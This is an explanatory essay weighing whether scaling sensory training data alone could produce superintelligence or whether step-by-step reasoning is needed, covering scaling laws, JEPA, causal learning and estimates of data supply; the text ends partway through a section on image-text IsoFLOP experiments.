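# Could scaling up sensory training data alone produce superintelligence, or is step-by-step reasoning needed?

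## What does each side of the debate claim?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that would outperform the most capable people at nearly every kind of mental work. Researchers who think it possible disagree about what it would require. Some claim that a large enough neural network will surpass human ability if it is trained on enough images, sound, video and recordings from robots. Others claim that no amount of training is enough by itself, and that a system must also do additional computation on each hard problem when it answers, by writing out intermediate steps or searching among alternatives.

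The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the meaning of words, especially "alone". Stating either view exactly requires a few technical terms.

### Superintelligence and human-level intelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every area, from scientific creativity to social skill and general wisdom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives nearly the same definition, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The system could be a digital computer or a mass of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman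 in only one domain. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, even though such groups achieve things that no single person could.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score systems on ten equally weighted abilities, including memory, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and hearing. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define it as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their definition of superintelligence is more demanding than Bostrom's. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands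 of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Even by Bostrom's milder standard, superintelligence is far beyond AGI. This gap is easy to overlook because many of the best-known statements in the debate are about human-level AI. An argument that some method will produce a system that matches an educated adult does not necessarily show that it will produce one far above the best scientists.

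### How pictures and sounds become training data

Most large AI models use a network design called the transformer, which operates on a sequence of small units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. An image is usually cut into a grid of square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). The network converts these into a vector of fixed length and adds a marker for the patch's position. Some systems also replace each patch with the number of the nearest entry in a learned catalogue of several thousand visual elements, so that the picture, like a sentence, becomes a string of whole numbers.

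At 24 frames a second, video cut into the same patches produces 4,704 tokens per second, or half that if each token covers a patch across two consecutive frames. Engineers turn sound into tokens by cutting it into short slices, and they can turn a robot's joint angles and force readings into tokens by rounding them to a fixed set of values.

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, turns these sequences into a guessing game. The network receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numerical weights on its internal connections, to reduce the average error:

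L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69 on this scale, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Variants exist for sensory data. In some, engineers hide part of an image and penalise the network for the difference between its reconstruction and the real pixels. The computer scientist Yann LeCun prefers a design called JEPA, which predicts a compressed summary of the missing part and discards unpredictable detail, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains. (The publication shares its name with the network design.)

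This training needs no human labels, so almost any recording can serve as data. But L contains no term for truth, usefulness or sound reasoning, so a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) acquires abilities beyond prediction only because they lower its prediction error. Much of the case for and against scaling sensory data depends on how much a model can acquire this way.

### Scaling laws and the cost of training

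Researchers became confident in larger training runs because error falls in a regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. A common form is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove because the data are partly random. Researchers train smaller models of various sizes, fit the remaining constants to the results, and extrapolate to larger ones. If α is 0.3, using ten times as many parameters halves the term A/N^α, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase, so returns diminish predictably.

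The computation that a training run requires is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 has a simple origin. Running one token through the network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model of 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. (In designs that activate only part of the network for each token, N counts the active part. The formula also ignores some costs that grow with the length of the sequence, which for long videos are not small.)

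With compute (C) fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, and the split between model size and data that gives the lowest error is called "compute-optimal". Genewein and colleagues cite the language model Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little data for their size. For the sensory side of the debate, this means that making a model larger helps little unless its training data also grows.

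Scaling laws describe prediction error, which is only loosely linked to the abilities that matter in the debate about superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues say the main uncertainty about the scaling route is whether steady falls in error will bring smooth gains in ability, sudden new abilities or a plateau. They also note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down, and that some apparent leaps in ability may result from how researchers scored the tests.

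### Deliberation

Once trained, a model can answer a question in a single pass or by deliberating. In a single pass, it produces its answer directly, using roughly the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. Deliberation is any method that uses more computation than this. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out intermediate steps, each of which becomes input for the next. In tree-of-thought, it proposes several candidate steps at each stage, a scoring procedure ranks them, and the search continues from the promising ones. A simpler method is to sample many answers and pick one.

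Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, making attempts that earn a reward more likely in future. Developers now use it for tasks where software can check each attempt, such as writing program code and mathematical proofs. Models that have learned this way to produce long chains of thought before answering are called reasoning models. Reinforcement learning happens during training and chain-of-thought happens when the model answers, but developers now use the first to teach the second, which is one reason the two camps are hard to separate.

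### Two senses of "alone"

In the strict sense, "sensory training alone" means that a model learns only by predicting recorded sensory data. It never acts in the world or practises tasks for reward, and it gives each answer in a single pass. The data can include robot recordings, as long as the model did not choose the robot's actions.

Even this strict version of the claim is imprecise, because sensory data can include writing, as in a film of a lecturer at a blackboard. A video model could in principle generate footage of a mathematician working through a proof line by line, which would be chain-of-thought in pictures. Proponents of the strict claim have to exclude such footage, since otherwise the model would be using the step-by-step reasoning that the other side says is needed.

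In the broad sense, the claim is that pretraining on a mixture of text, images, sound and video ("multimodal" pretraining) contributes most to a model's abilities, and ordinary further training follows. This is much easier to defend, though it depends on how one measures the contribution. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later training stages, often made up of artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have started to match and overtake pretraining in the amount of computation used. But most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, according to Transformer, which describes reinforcement learning as refining how models reason over that knowledge. Because the pretraining data is mostly text, the success of today's models is better evidence for the importance of pretraining in general than for that of sensory pretraining.

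Prominent researchers who defend the strict sense are hard to find. The nearest thing is a theoretical argument about prediction in general. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and cite results suggesting that its predictive part could in principle provide most of the agent's capability. On that view, pretraining a huge predictor is a limited, practical approximation of an ideal one. But the AIXI recipe would add explicit planning on top of the predictor, including search at answer time, and their example of a broad training set is the text of the internet.

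Several people's views are closer to the broad sense, though none matches it exactly. Bostrom, describing a route that imitates the brain, listed a rich flow of sensory input as one requirement, alongside suitable learning rules, hardware and an initial architecture. He thought sensory input was the easy one to provide, since cameras, microphones and touch sensors already existed. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but he gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will change, often given an action. His plan relies heavily on watching and listening, but it also includes a second system that acts and learns from the consequences, so it doesn't fit the strict sense.

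Not every critic of scaling advocates step-by-step reasoning. Transformer rightly groups Yann LeCun, David Silver and Yuan Cao as sceptics of scaling, but they would replace it with quite different things. LeCun's remark that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI is an objection to a particular kind of model. Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind, is betting on systems that learn from their own experience and play, without imitating human data. Cao, of Unreasonable Labs, wants to join language models to explicit symbolic reasoning.

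### An essay for both sides

The most familiar argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. In speech recognition and computer vision, systems that learned statistical patterns from data replaced hand-built models of the vocal tract or of edges and shapes. People who favor more sensory training can point to these cases. But the essay's opening example is chess, where the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and hardly any learning. In Go, about twenty years later, success came from combining search with learning through self-play.

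Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. His essay argues against hand-coded expertise and doesn't favor either side of this debate, since pretraining is a form of learning and tree-of-thought is a form of search. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. They attribute the gains to more efficient search, which can itself use learning, for example to estimate which positions are worth exploring.

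Developers of the leading systems of late 2026 all pretrain a large transformer, train it further with reinforcement learning, and let it deliberate before it answers. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* says reasoning models have been central to capability improvements over the last two years. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model performance. The specifications in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) list text and images as Fable 5.2's inputs, with no video or sound, and users cannot turn its reasoning off. This is only weak evidence about what superintelligence would require, because companies choose the combination of methods that works best for customers now, and its success doesn't show which methods were necessary.

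### Three separate questions

A single superintelligence trained on sensory data alone would show that scaling such data is enough, but the failures of existing models cannot show that it isn't, because a defender can always reply that the next model will be larger. Anyone arguing that it isn't enough therefore needs to explain why more of the same data would not help. Adding step-by-step reasoning may not be enough either. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods combined, including such reasoning, fall short of AGI, and they list the ability to keep learning after training among the things still missing.

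Whether sensory data is necessary depends partly on the definition of intelligence. Vision and hearing are two of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score, so a system that can neither see nor hear could not exceed 80% on their scale, however good it is at mathematics. They deliberately leave out touch and motor skill. However, a system that can interpret images need not have got its intelligence from them. It might learn nearly everything from text and learn to interpret images in a short later stage. The harder question is whether large amounts of sensory data supply some understanding that text cannot.

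A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model that answers at once, or a smaller one that works for longer on each question. Genewein and colleagues hold that extra computation at answer time can, to some degree, expand a model's abilities independently of its size. They also warn that very large models may hinder deliberation, since each step takes more computation. The dispute is largely about efficiency if scale and deliberation can replace each other on every task, but it is about what intelligence requires if, on some tasks, no amount of one makes up for a lack of the other.

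Whether sensory data is sufficient for superintelligence and whether it is necessary are separate questions. Someone might think that text and deliberation are enough, and so deny that sensory data is either sufficient or necessary. LeCun's programme treats rich sensory learning as essential but passive observation as insufficient.

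## Why might predicting sensory data lead to superintelligence, and why might it not?

The theoretical argument that sensory data could be enough for superintelligence is based on prediction. Someone who understands a situation usually predicts what comes next better than someone who has only memorised what tends to happen. If the same is true of neural networks, a network whose predictions keep improving must understand more and more, and there is no obvious reason for this to stop at the human level.

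The argument that predicting sensory data leads to superintelligence needs three premises. First, a model can lower its prediction error only so far without representing the causes of its data. Second, once it has learned the easy patterns, it can reduce its error further only by learning the hard ones, which take intelligence to predict. Third, human skill does not limit the causes of the data, so training still rewards improvement after the model surpasses people.

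### Prediction as a route to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, is the best-known defender of the first premise. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text a projection of the world. He said that a network that compresses text well enough learns some representation of the process that produced it. (Better prediction allows better compression, because software can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if a model gave it probability p.) His example was a detective novel that stops just before the culprit's name, where predicting the name well requires following the clues. The same month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a good enough predictor could also extrapolate how a person wiser than any real one would behave.

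The usual source for the second premise is Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which follows a language model through training. At first the model needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words to just under 3. At around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. The later gains are small. Knowing that Janelle is "she" and not "he" saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering ten sentences later that a character has died saves far less. Gwern concludes that the last fraction of a bit of improvement depends on understanding causality, common sense and other people's intentions. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests more cautiously that small late reductions in error could be disproportionately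 valuable.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) discusses the third premise. It supposes that the internet contains a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying, but to predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which is far harder. Similarly, nature determined the numbers in the results section of a scientific paper, and the scientists who wrote them down may have been unable to predict them.

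Yudkowsky went further and claimed that the training task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected under the post that a perfect score may be beyond any learner, so its difficulty doesn't show how far a real network will get. One argued that predicting the signals in a human retina well enough to function as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are themselves predictors of the next piece of sense data. If so, that task has no upper limit either, yet people who do it all their lives still end up with human intelligence. So the third premise holds only in a weaker form. Training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but a network may not be able to improve that far.

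Yudkowsky points out that people spend hours or days on some of the text that a model must predict in a single pass, which has only as many serial steps as the model has layers (he guessed about 200 for GPT-4). He concedes that no such model will factor large numbers this way. A training objective can therefore reward an ability that a single pass has too few steps to carry out, and advocates of step-by-step reasoning want to supply the missing steps.

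### From text to video

Yudkowsky wrote only about text. Gwern wrote mainly about text, though he includes videos among the data in which people leave traces of logic and causality. Sutskever also argued about text, but when Huang asked whether a model could learn the physics of the world just by watching videos, he answered "Yes" and did not elaborate. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who treats predictive training as the same whether the data are language, code or pixels. This is mathematically correct, since the formula for prediction error does not depend on what the tokens represent.

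The third premise is, if anything, stronger for video. Storms and growing embryos have no human author, and a model that could predict from footage how either would develop would already be better at this than any person. The first premise also applies to video, because physical objects and the people who move them cause the images.

Only the second premise is weaker for sensory data than for text. People write down what they think is worth saying, so a page of text packs reasons and conclusions into a few hundred tokens. A camera records whatever is in front of it, which is mostly how things look, and the footage shows people's thinking only through what they do and say.

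### A glass falling off a table

A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a ten-second video shows a glass sliding off a table 75 centimetres high and breaking on the floor. At 4,704 tokens a second, the clip contains 47,040 tokens, each of which is one of 8,192 possible visual elements. An untrained model that assigns every element equal probability has an error of ln 8,192 ≈ 9.0 per token, or about 424,000 for the clip.

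In training, the model first learns that walls stay where they are from one frame to the next, that wood has a grain, and that shadows have soft edges, none of which has anything to do with falling. Suppose this reduces the error to 3.0 per token, and that nearly all the remaining error is camera noise and flicker, which no model could predict.

The fall lasts √(2 × 0.75 / 9.8) ≈ 0.39 seconds, or about nine frames. A model that has learned nothing about falling might assign equal probability to eight positions for the glass in each new frame. This adds ln 8 ≈ 2.1 to its loss per frame, or about 19 over the whole fall.

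| Source of error | Error over the clip | Can training remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Texture, lighting and static background | about 283,000 | Yes, without any physics |
| Camera noise and flicker | about 141,000 | No |
| Position of the falling glass | about 19 | Yes, by learning how things fall |

The figures for the visual elements and the noise are invented, but the fall would still be a tiny share of the total under most plausible choices. In this example, a model can eliminate two thirds of its error without learning how a glass falls, and learning that would reduce its average error by only 0.0004 per token.

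Even those 19 units don't require physics. Gravity makes the glass travel 1.7 centimetres further in each frame than in the one before, which is about 2.5 pixels if the picture is 1.5 metres across. A model that repeats the glass's last movement is therefore nearly right, but it has learned nothing that applies to a pendulum or a bouncing ball. When the glass breaks, the path of each shard depends partly on flaws too small for the camera to resolve, so much of that error is also irreducible.

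Defenders of scale have a reasonable answer, which Gwern gives for arithmetic. Memorising sums is easier for a small network than learning addition, but the internet contains too many sums to memorise, so eventually the simplest model that predicts them all is one that adds. By analogy, with enough footage of falls, throws and spills, a separate trick for each would take up more of the network than a single account of gravity. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) similarly explains scaling laws as the result of increasingly rare features in natural data. On that account, a model would still learn the physics of falling, but later than it learns texture.

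We don't know how much later, and we can't work it out from the average error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging over tokens hides useful information about what a language model will be able to do. If physics generally accounts for as few tokens as it does in the falling glass example, this problem should be worse for video.

Sutskever has become less confident in scale. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having seen little of the world beyond his parents' house. He suggested that evolution may have supplied much of that skill. If it did, how quickly children learn to see is poor evidence that watching is enough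 for a network that starts from nothing.

### LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels

LeCun, who thinks that children learn far more from watching than from language, accepts much of the argument from prediction. He objects to predicting pixels, because it uses a network's capacity on detail that is impossible or pointless to predict. If a network must produce a single image and is trained to minimize squared error, its best output when the future is uncertain is the average of the possible images, which for a breaking glass is a grey smear. A network that outputs probabilities can avoid the smear, but it still has to model irrelevant detail, such as the texture of a carpet.

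A model trained to predict sensory data wastes capacity mostly on details that it can learn to predict but that hardly matter, such as how the grain of a table shifts as the camera moves. Pure noise is less of a problem because once the model has learned that some flicker is random, extra capacity won't reduce its error further.

JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture, moves the prediction from pixels to summaries. In a typical version for video, one training step goes like this:

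1. Software hides large regions of a clip, usually across many frames.
2. A network called the context encoder converts the visible part, x, into a set of vectors, f(x).
3. A second network, the target encoder, processes the complete clip, y, and produces vectors for the hidden regions, g(y).
4. A smaller network, the predictor P, receives f(x) and the positions h of the hidden regions, and guesses the target vectors.
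5. The training procedure adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between guess and target, ‖P(f(x), h) − g(y)‖.

That last expression doesn't include pixels, so the encoders can discard the grain of the wood and keep the position and speed of the glass.

They could also drop everything. If both encoders gave the same vector for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the error would be zero, though the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse and have two main ways to prevent it. One is to keep training from adjusting the target encoder directly. Its parameters instead follow those of the context encoder as a slow average:

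θ_g ← m × θ_g + (1 − m) × θ_f

with m just below 1. At m = 0.999, the target encoder needs about 700 steps to move halfway towards a new setting. Training therefore can't reduce the error in any one step by making the targets simpler. This works well in practice, but it is not a guarantee, since the collapsed state still has zero error.

The other way is to add penalties to the training objective. A variance penalty raises the error when any component of the vectors varies too little across a batch of clips, so the network no longer scores well by producing the same vector for every clip. A second penalty, on correlations between components, stops the network from avoiding the first by copying one varying number into every position.

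JEPA has a drawback for the argument from prediction, because it can reduce its error by leaving something out of the summary instead of predicting it better. A weak model can't distinguish a difficult regularity from noise. For example, whether a glass will break or bounce depends on its thickness and on the floor, but an encoder that can't yet work this out may gain by discarding those clues. The penalties require the vectors to vary, but they don't specify what information the vectors must carry. If the hardest regularities really are the most valuable, JEPA weakens the pressure to learn them, whereas pixel prediction keeps that pressure but adds much more pressure to predict texture. It isn't obvious which is worse. Either way, the disagreement is about what to predict, and a successful JEPA would still support the importance of sensory data.

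### Watching and intervening

A more basic objection, whether the model predicts pixels or summaries, is that it may predict recordings well without capturing what causes what. Suppose that over many days a camera records a barometer and the weather that follows. The needle is low and a storm follows on 30% of days, low with no storm on 10%, high with a storm on 10%, and high with no storm on 50%. Storms therefore follow 75% of low readings. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm stays at 40%, its overall frequency, whereas it would be 75% if needles caused storms. Yet a model in which needles cause storms can have the same prediction error on the recordings as one in which they don't, so more recordings of the same kind will never show which model is right.

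The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, distinguishes questions about what we will observe from questions about what would happen if we intervened. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem that observational data are almost always insufficient to answer questions about interventions. Adding assumptions about how the world produced the data can sometimes make these questions answerable.

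Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must learn an approximately correct causal model of its environment if it is to keep making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to that environment. A doctor faces such a change when moving to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. The proof measures the agent's decisions by regret, the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the model's error shrinks in proportion to it. The proof recovers the model by presenting the agent with mixtures of changes and noting where its preferred decision switches, because the switching points determine both the probabilities and the direction of cause and effect. Richens and Everitt also tested this method on 1,000 simulated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables.

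Robust agents therefore need a causal model, and passive data are not always enough to determine one. The theorem applies only to agents that are robust to interventions on every variable in their environment, and only to decisions that don't alter the situation, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this work and shows that an agent that optimises only for immediate results doesn't need to learn how its actions change the world. That exception is unlikely to apply to a superintelligence, which would have to carry out long projects in unfamiliar conditions.

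Video is also better evidence about causes than the barometer example implies. It shows causes before their effects, and it shows people constantly pushing, dropping and breaking things, which amounts to many informal experiments. But people act for reasons the camera doesn't record, and those reasons can reintroduce misleading correlations.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) accept that a passive learner can't discover a new causal structure by watching, but argue that it might learn how to run experiments and then discover the structure once it can act. They trained a network only to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables, whose connections changed in every episode. The expert altered each variable in turn to see its effects, then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as large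 as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training data, but it did in the test, where the network could intervene for itself. The network detected the new link and scored close to the optimum. In a version with ten variables, it also chose the right experiments for combinations it had never encountered.

This is good evidence against the claim that passive training can never lead to causal knowledge. It doesn't support the strict version of "sensory data alone", in which the model never acts, because follow-up experiments confirmed that observing at test time could not replace intervening. The training data also consisted of an expert's experiments with every action labelled, and ordinary footage has no such labels. When Lampinen and colleagues moved to a more complex environment that the network saw as pixels, it learned with the support of explanations in words. Explanations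 also allowed networks to generalise correctly from data in which the possible causes were perfectly confounded. A model that can't experiment may therefore learn more from a sentence explaining why a glass fell than from many more videos of falling glasses.

### Joining the senses together

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, rejects the idea that general intelligence will come from adding sight and action to language. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he argues that problems such as untying a knot or sweeping a floor cannot be reduced to manipulating symbols, and that a network trained to predict tokens will not learn about the world if something easier works as well.

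His evidence is a network that other researchers trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its internal activity, which suggested it had built a model of the game. Later analysis found that it relied on rules of thumb that don't hold in every game, for example that square B4 is empty if it hasn't appeared before A4 in the list of moves. Richens and Everitt interpret the same network more favourably. When researchers altered its internal picture of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. Both findings can be true, because the network may have a usable but patchy model. A video model that had learned to extrapolate the falling glass by a few pixels would probably have a similar one.

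Spiegel's second complaint is that engineers often train a separate module for each kind of sensory data and then map the outputs into a shared space of vectors. Early systems pushed the vector for a picture towards the vector for its caption, although one picture can have many correct captions and one instruction can have many correct movements. Later systems are less rigid, but Spiegel thinks each module's decoder still supplies much of the meaning, so a concept may differ between words and pictures. He would use one perception system for text, images and video and one action system for writing and moving, and let the network learn through interaction.

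Much of this argument is about design. An engineer could accept it and still rely on scale by training one network on all the tokens together from the start. Spiegel also includes physical skill in his definition of AGI, so a system that surpassed every scientist but couldn't wash dishes would not meet it, though it might come close to meeting Bostrom's.

Spiegel's point about concepts is harder to answer with a new design. People spent hundreds of thousands of years developing the ideas that now appear in text and captions, and a model trained on that material learns the ideas without having to invent them. Raw video contains fewer ready-made ideas, so a model that found useful new concepts in it would come closer to what Spiegel asks for. He doubts that watching is enough, and wants agents that form concepts by acting in a world and communicating with one another.

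## How much sensory data is there, and how much does training on it take?

Yann LeCun often argues for sensory learning by comparing a young child with a language model. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, put the model's training text at 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person who read for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to finish it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and about 2 million optic nerve fibres have each carried roughly 1 byte a second to the brain:

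16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

By these figures, the child has taken in slightly more data than the model. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have taken in 0.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about half the child's total.

The comparison used to favour the child far more. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumed 10 bytes a second per optic nerve fibre and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each. He concluded that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than a language model, and had overtaken it within 300 waking hours. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he gave the same rate, estimating that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. LeCun (2025) was already using the lower rate in September of that year. Most of the change comes from this tenfold cut, for which his slides give no derivation.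 The rest comes from a 4.5-fold increase in the text, because he now assumes three times as many tokens, at 3 bytes each instead of 2. With the present figures, the child needs about 12,500 waking hours, or just over three years, to catch up.

If a child had 50 times more data, as in the old version, language models might simply have too little, and video would be an obvious remedy. In the new version the amounts are roughly equal, so quantity can't explain why a child understands falling objects better than a chatbot does, and the argument has to depend on what the data contain. LeCun seems to accept this. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now grants that video is redundant but considers it dense with information about how the world works.

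### How much does a child take in?

LeCun's estimate that a child takes in roughly as much data as the text contains may be too high. He now assumes that the optic nerves carry 16 megabits a second, but other estimates run from about 1 to 10 megabits. Over 16,000 hours, those lower rates give between 7 and 72 trillion bytes, less than the 90 trillion bytes of text in his comparison.

The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) calculates how fast a child would have to take in data to match a language model. Llama 65B, which Meta released that year, trained on 22.4 trillion bits of text. A three-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 47 million seconds in total, so the child would have to take in 474 kilobits a second to match the model. Even the lowest estimate for the optic nerves is above that. The same calculation for LeCun's 30 trillion tokens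 gives 15 megabits a second, which is above the highest of those other estimates. On this measure, language models may have overtaken small children in the past few years just because developers collected more text.

The range of estimates becomes enormous if we count at other points in the nervous system. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person's information throughput is about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather at least a billion bits a second. Over the same four years, a child's senses would gather about 7 × 10¹⁵ bytes, 80 times the model's text, while the child's behaviour would amount to 72 megabytes, about a millionth of the model's text. The lower figure measures what people do, and a child may well learn things that it never acts on. But if the brain uses so little of what arrives, the number of bytes that enter the eye is a poor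 guide to how much data a child has learned from. Zheng and Meister regard the gap between the two rates as unexplained.

Counting in tokens changes the answer again. At the rate of 4,704 tokens a second used earlier for small-format video, a child's first four years come to about 271 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what the language model was trained on. That format is much coarser than human sight, but the choice of unit still matters a great deal because video compresses much further than text. The same video takes 3.6 megabytes a second as raw pixels and under 8 kilobytes a second as tokens from a catalogue of 8,192 visual elements.

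Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper limit on the speech around a child at about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens, more than 8,000 times as many. Rich sensory experience and inborn structure are two possible explanations for how children learn from so little language. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says a fair comparison would also include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that current models train on.

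LeCun's comparison shows that text isn't obviously the larger source of data, despite those 400,000 years of reading. But it can't show how much video a machine would need, because evolution may have given the child a head start, as Sutskever suggested.

### The supply of text and video

According to LeCun's slides, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, which is about 280 million hours a year. At 4,704 tokens a second, one year of uploads would be 4.7 quadrillion tokens, roughly 160 times the 30 trillion tokens of text. Keeping only one frame a second, at 196 tokens a frame, would reduce the total to about 200 trillion, still several times the amount of text.

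Researchers have used only a small part of the available sensory data. The video model V-JEPA 2 trained on about a million hours of video, according to LeCun. That is 62 times as much as a four-year-old has seen, but people upload that much to YouTube in 31 hours.

Text is scarcer, but LeCun's figure of 10¹⁴ bytes is better read as a minimum than as the total supply. He presents it on his slide as the training data of a typical language model, although The Next Web describes it as all the text on the internet. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes high-quality text as finite and close to running out, and gives this as a practical reason to train on vision.

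Not all of the video is useful. Uploads include copies, still pictures set to music and many hours of people talking to a camera, and a second copy of a clip adds tokens but almost no information. But YouTube is only one source. LeCun mentions that an Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors, each of which takes thousands of readings a second. Companies mostly keep such records private, though, and an aircraft's sensors cover a much narrower range of events than a video library. The supply of varied and informative sensory data might therefore limit training, even if the total amount of raw data is not an obvious limit for many years.

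### Finding the best split of compute

A large supply of video is useful only if developers can afford to train on it. For a given budget, they need to know how large the model should be and how many tokens it should process. The usual way to find out is the IsoFLOP method. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication, and "iso" means equal.) It works like this:

1. Fix a compute budget C, for example 10²¹ operations.
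2. Train models of several sizes, each with the whole budget. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 167 billion tokens and a model with 10 billion parameters gets 17 billion.
3. Plot each model's error against the logarithm of its size. The points usually form a U, because small models can't represent enough and large ones haven't seen enough data.
4. Fit a parabola through the points. Its lowest point gives the best size for that budget, N_opt, and the best number of tokens is D_opt = C / (6 × N_opt).
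5. Repeat this for other budgets and fit a straight line to the logarithm of N_opt against the logarithm of C.

The slope of the line is the exponent a in a pair of power laws:

N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

The exponents must add up to 1 because N × D always equals C/6. If both are 0.5, then when the budget grows 100 times larger, the model and the amount of data should each grow ten times larger. If b is larger than a, most of each increase should go to data, and researchers call such data "data-hungry".

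The exponents also follow from the general formula for error, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Replacing D with C/(6N) and looking for the lowest value of L gives

a = β / (α + β) and b = α / (α + β)

So b exceeds a when α exceeds β, meaning that the error due to limited model size shrinks faster as the model grows than the error due to limited data shrinks as the data grows. In a data-hungry domain, each doubling of the data removes a relatively small share of the remaining error.

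Measuring how quickly the lowest achievable error falls as the budget grows requires a separate fit, because neither exponent shows this. The fit usually has the form L(C) = E + K/C^γ, where L is the lowest achievable error, C is the budget, and E, K and γ are constants. A domain could need a lot of data and still improve fast, provided the developer supplies the data.

### Images need more data than text as models grow

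Tong and colleagues, a group at Meta and New York University that includes LeCun, applied the IsoFLOP method to networks that learn language and vision together from scratch. The networks learn text by predicting the next token. They learn images by diffusion, in which the network receives an image mixed with random noise and predicts the direction from the noise to the clean image. The image error is the squared difference between the predicted and true directions. Tong and colleagues measured it on held-out captioned images, and measured the language error on held-out web text.

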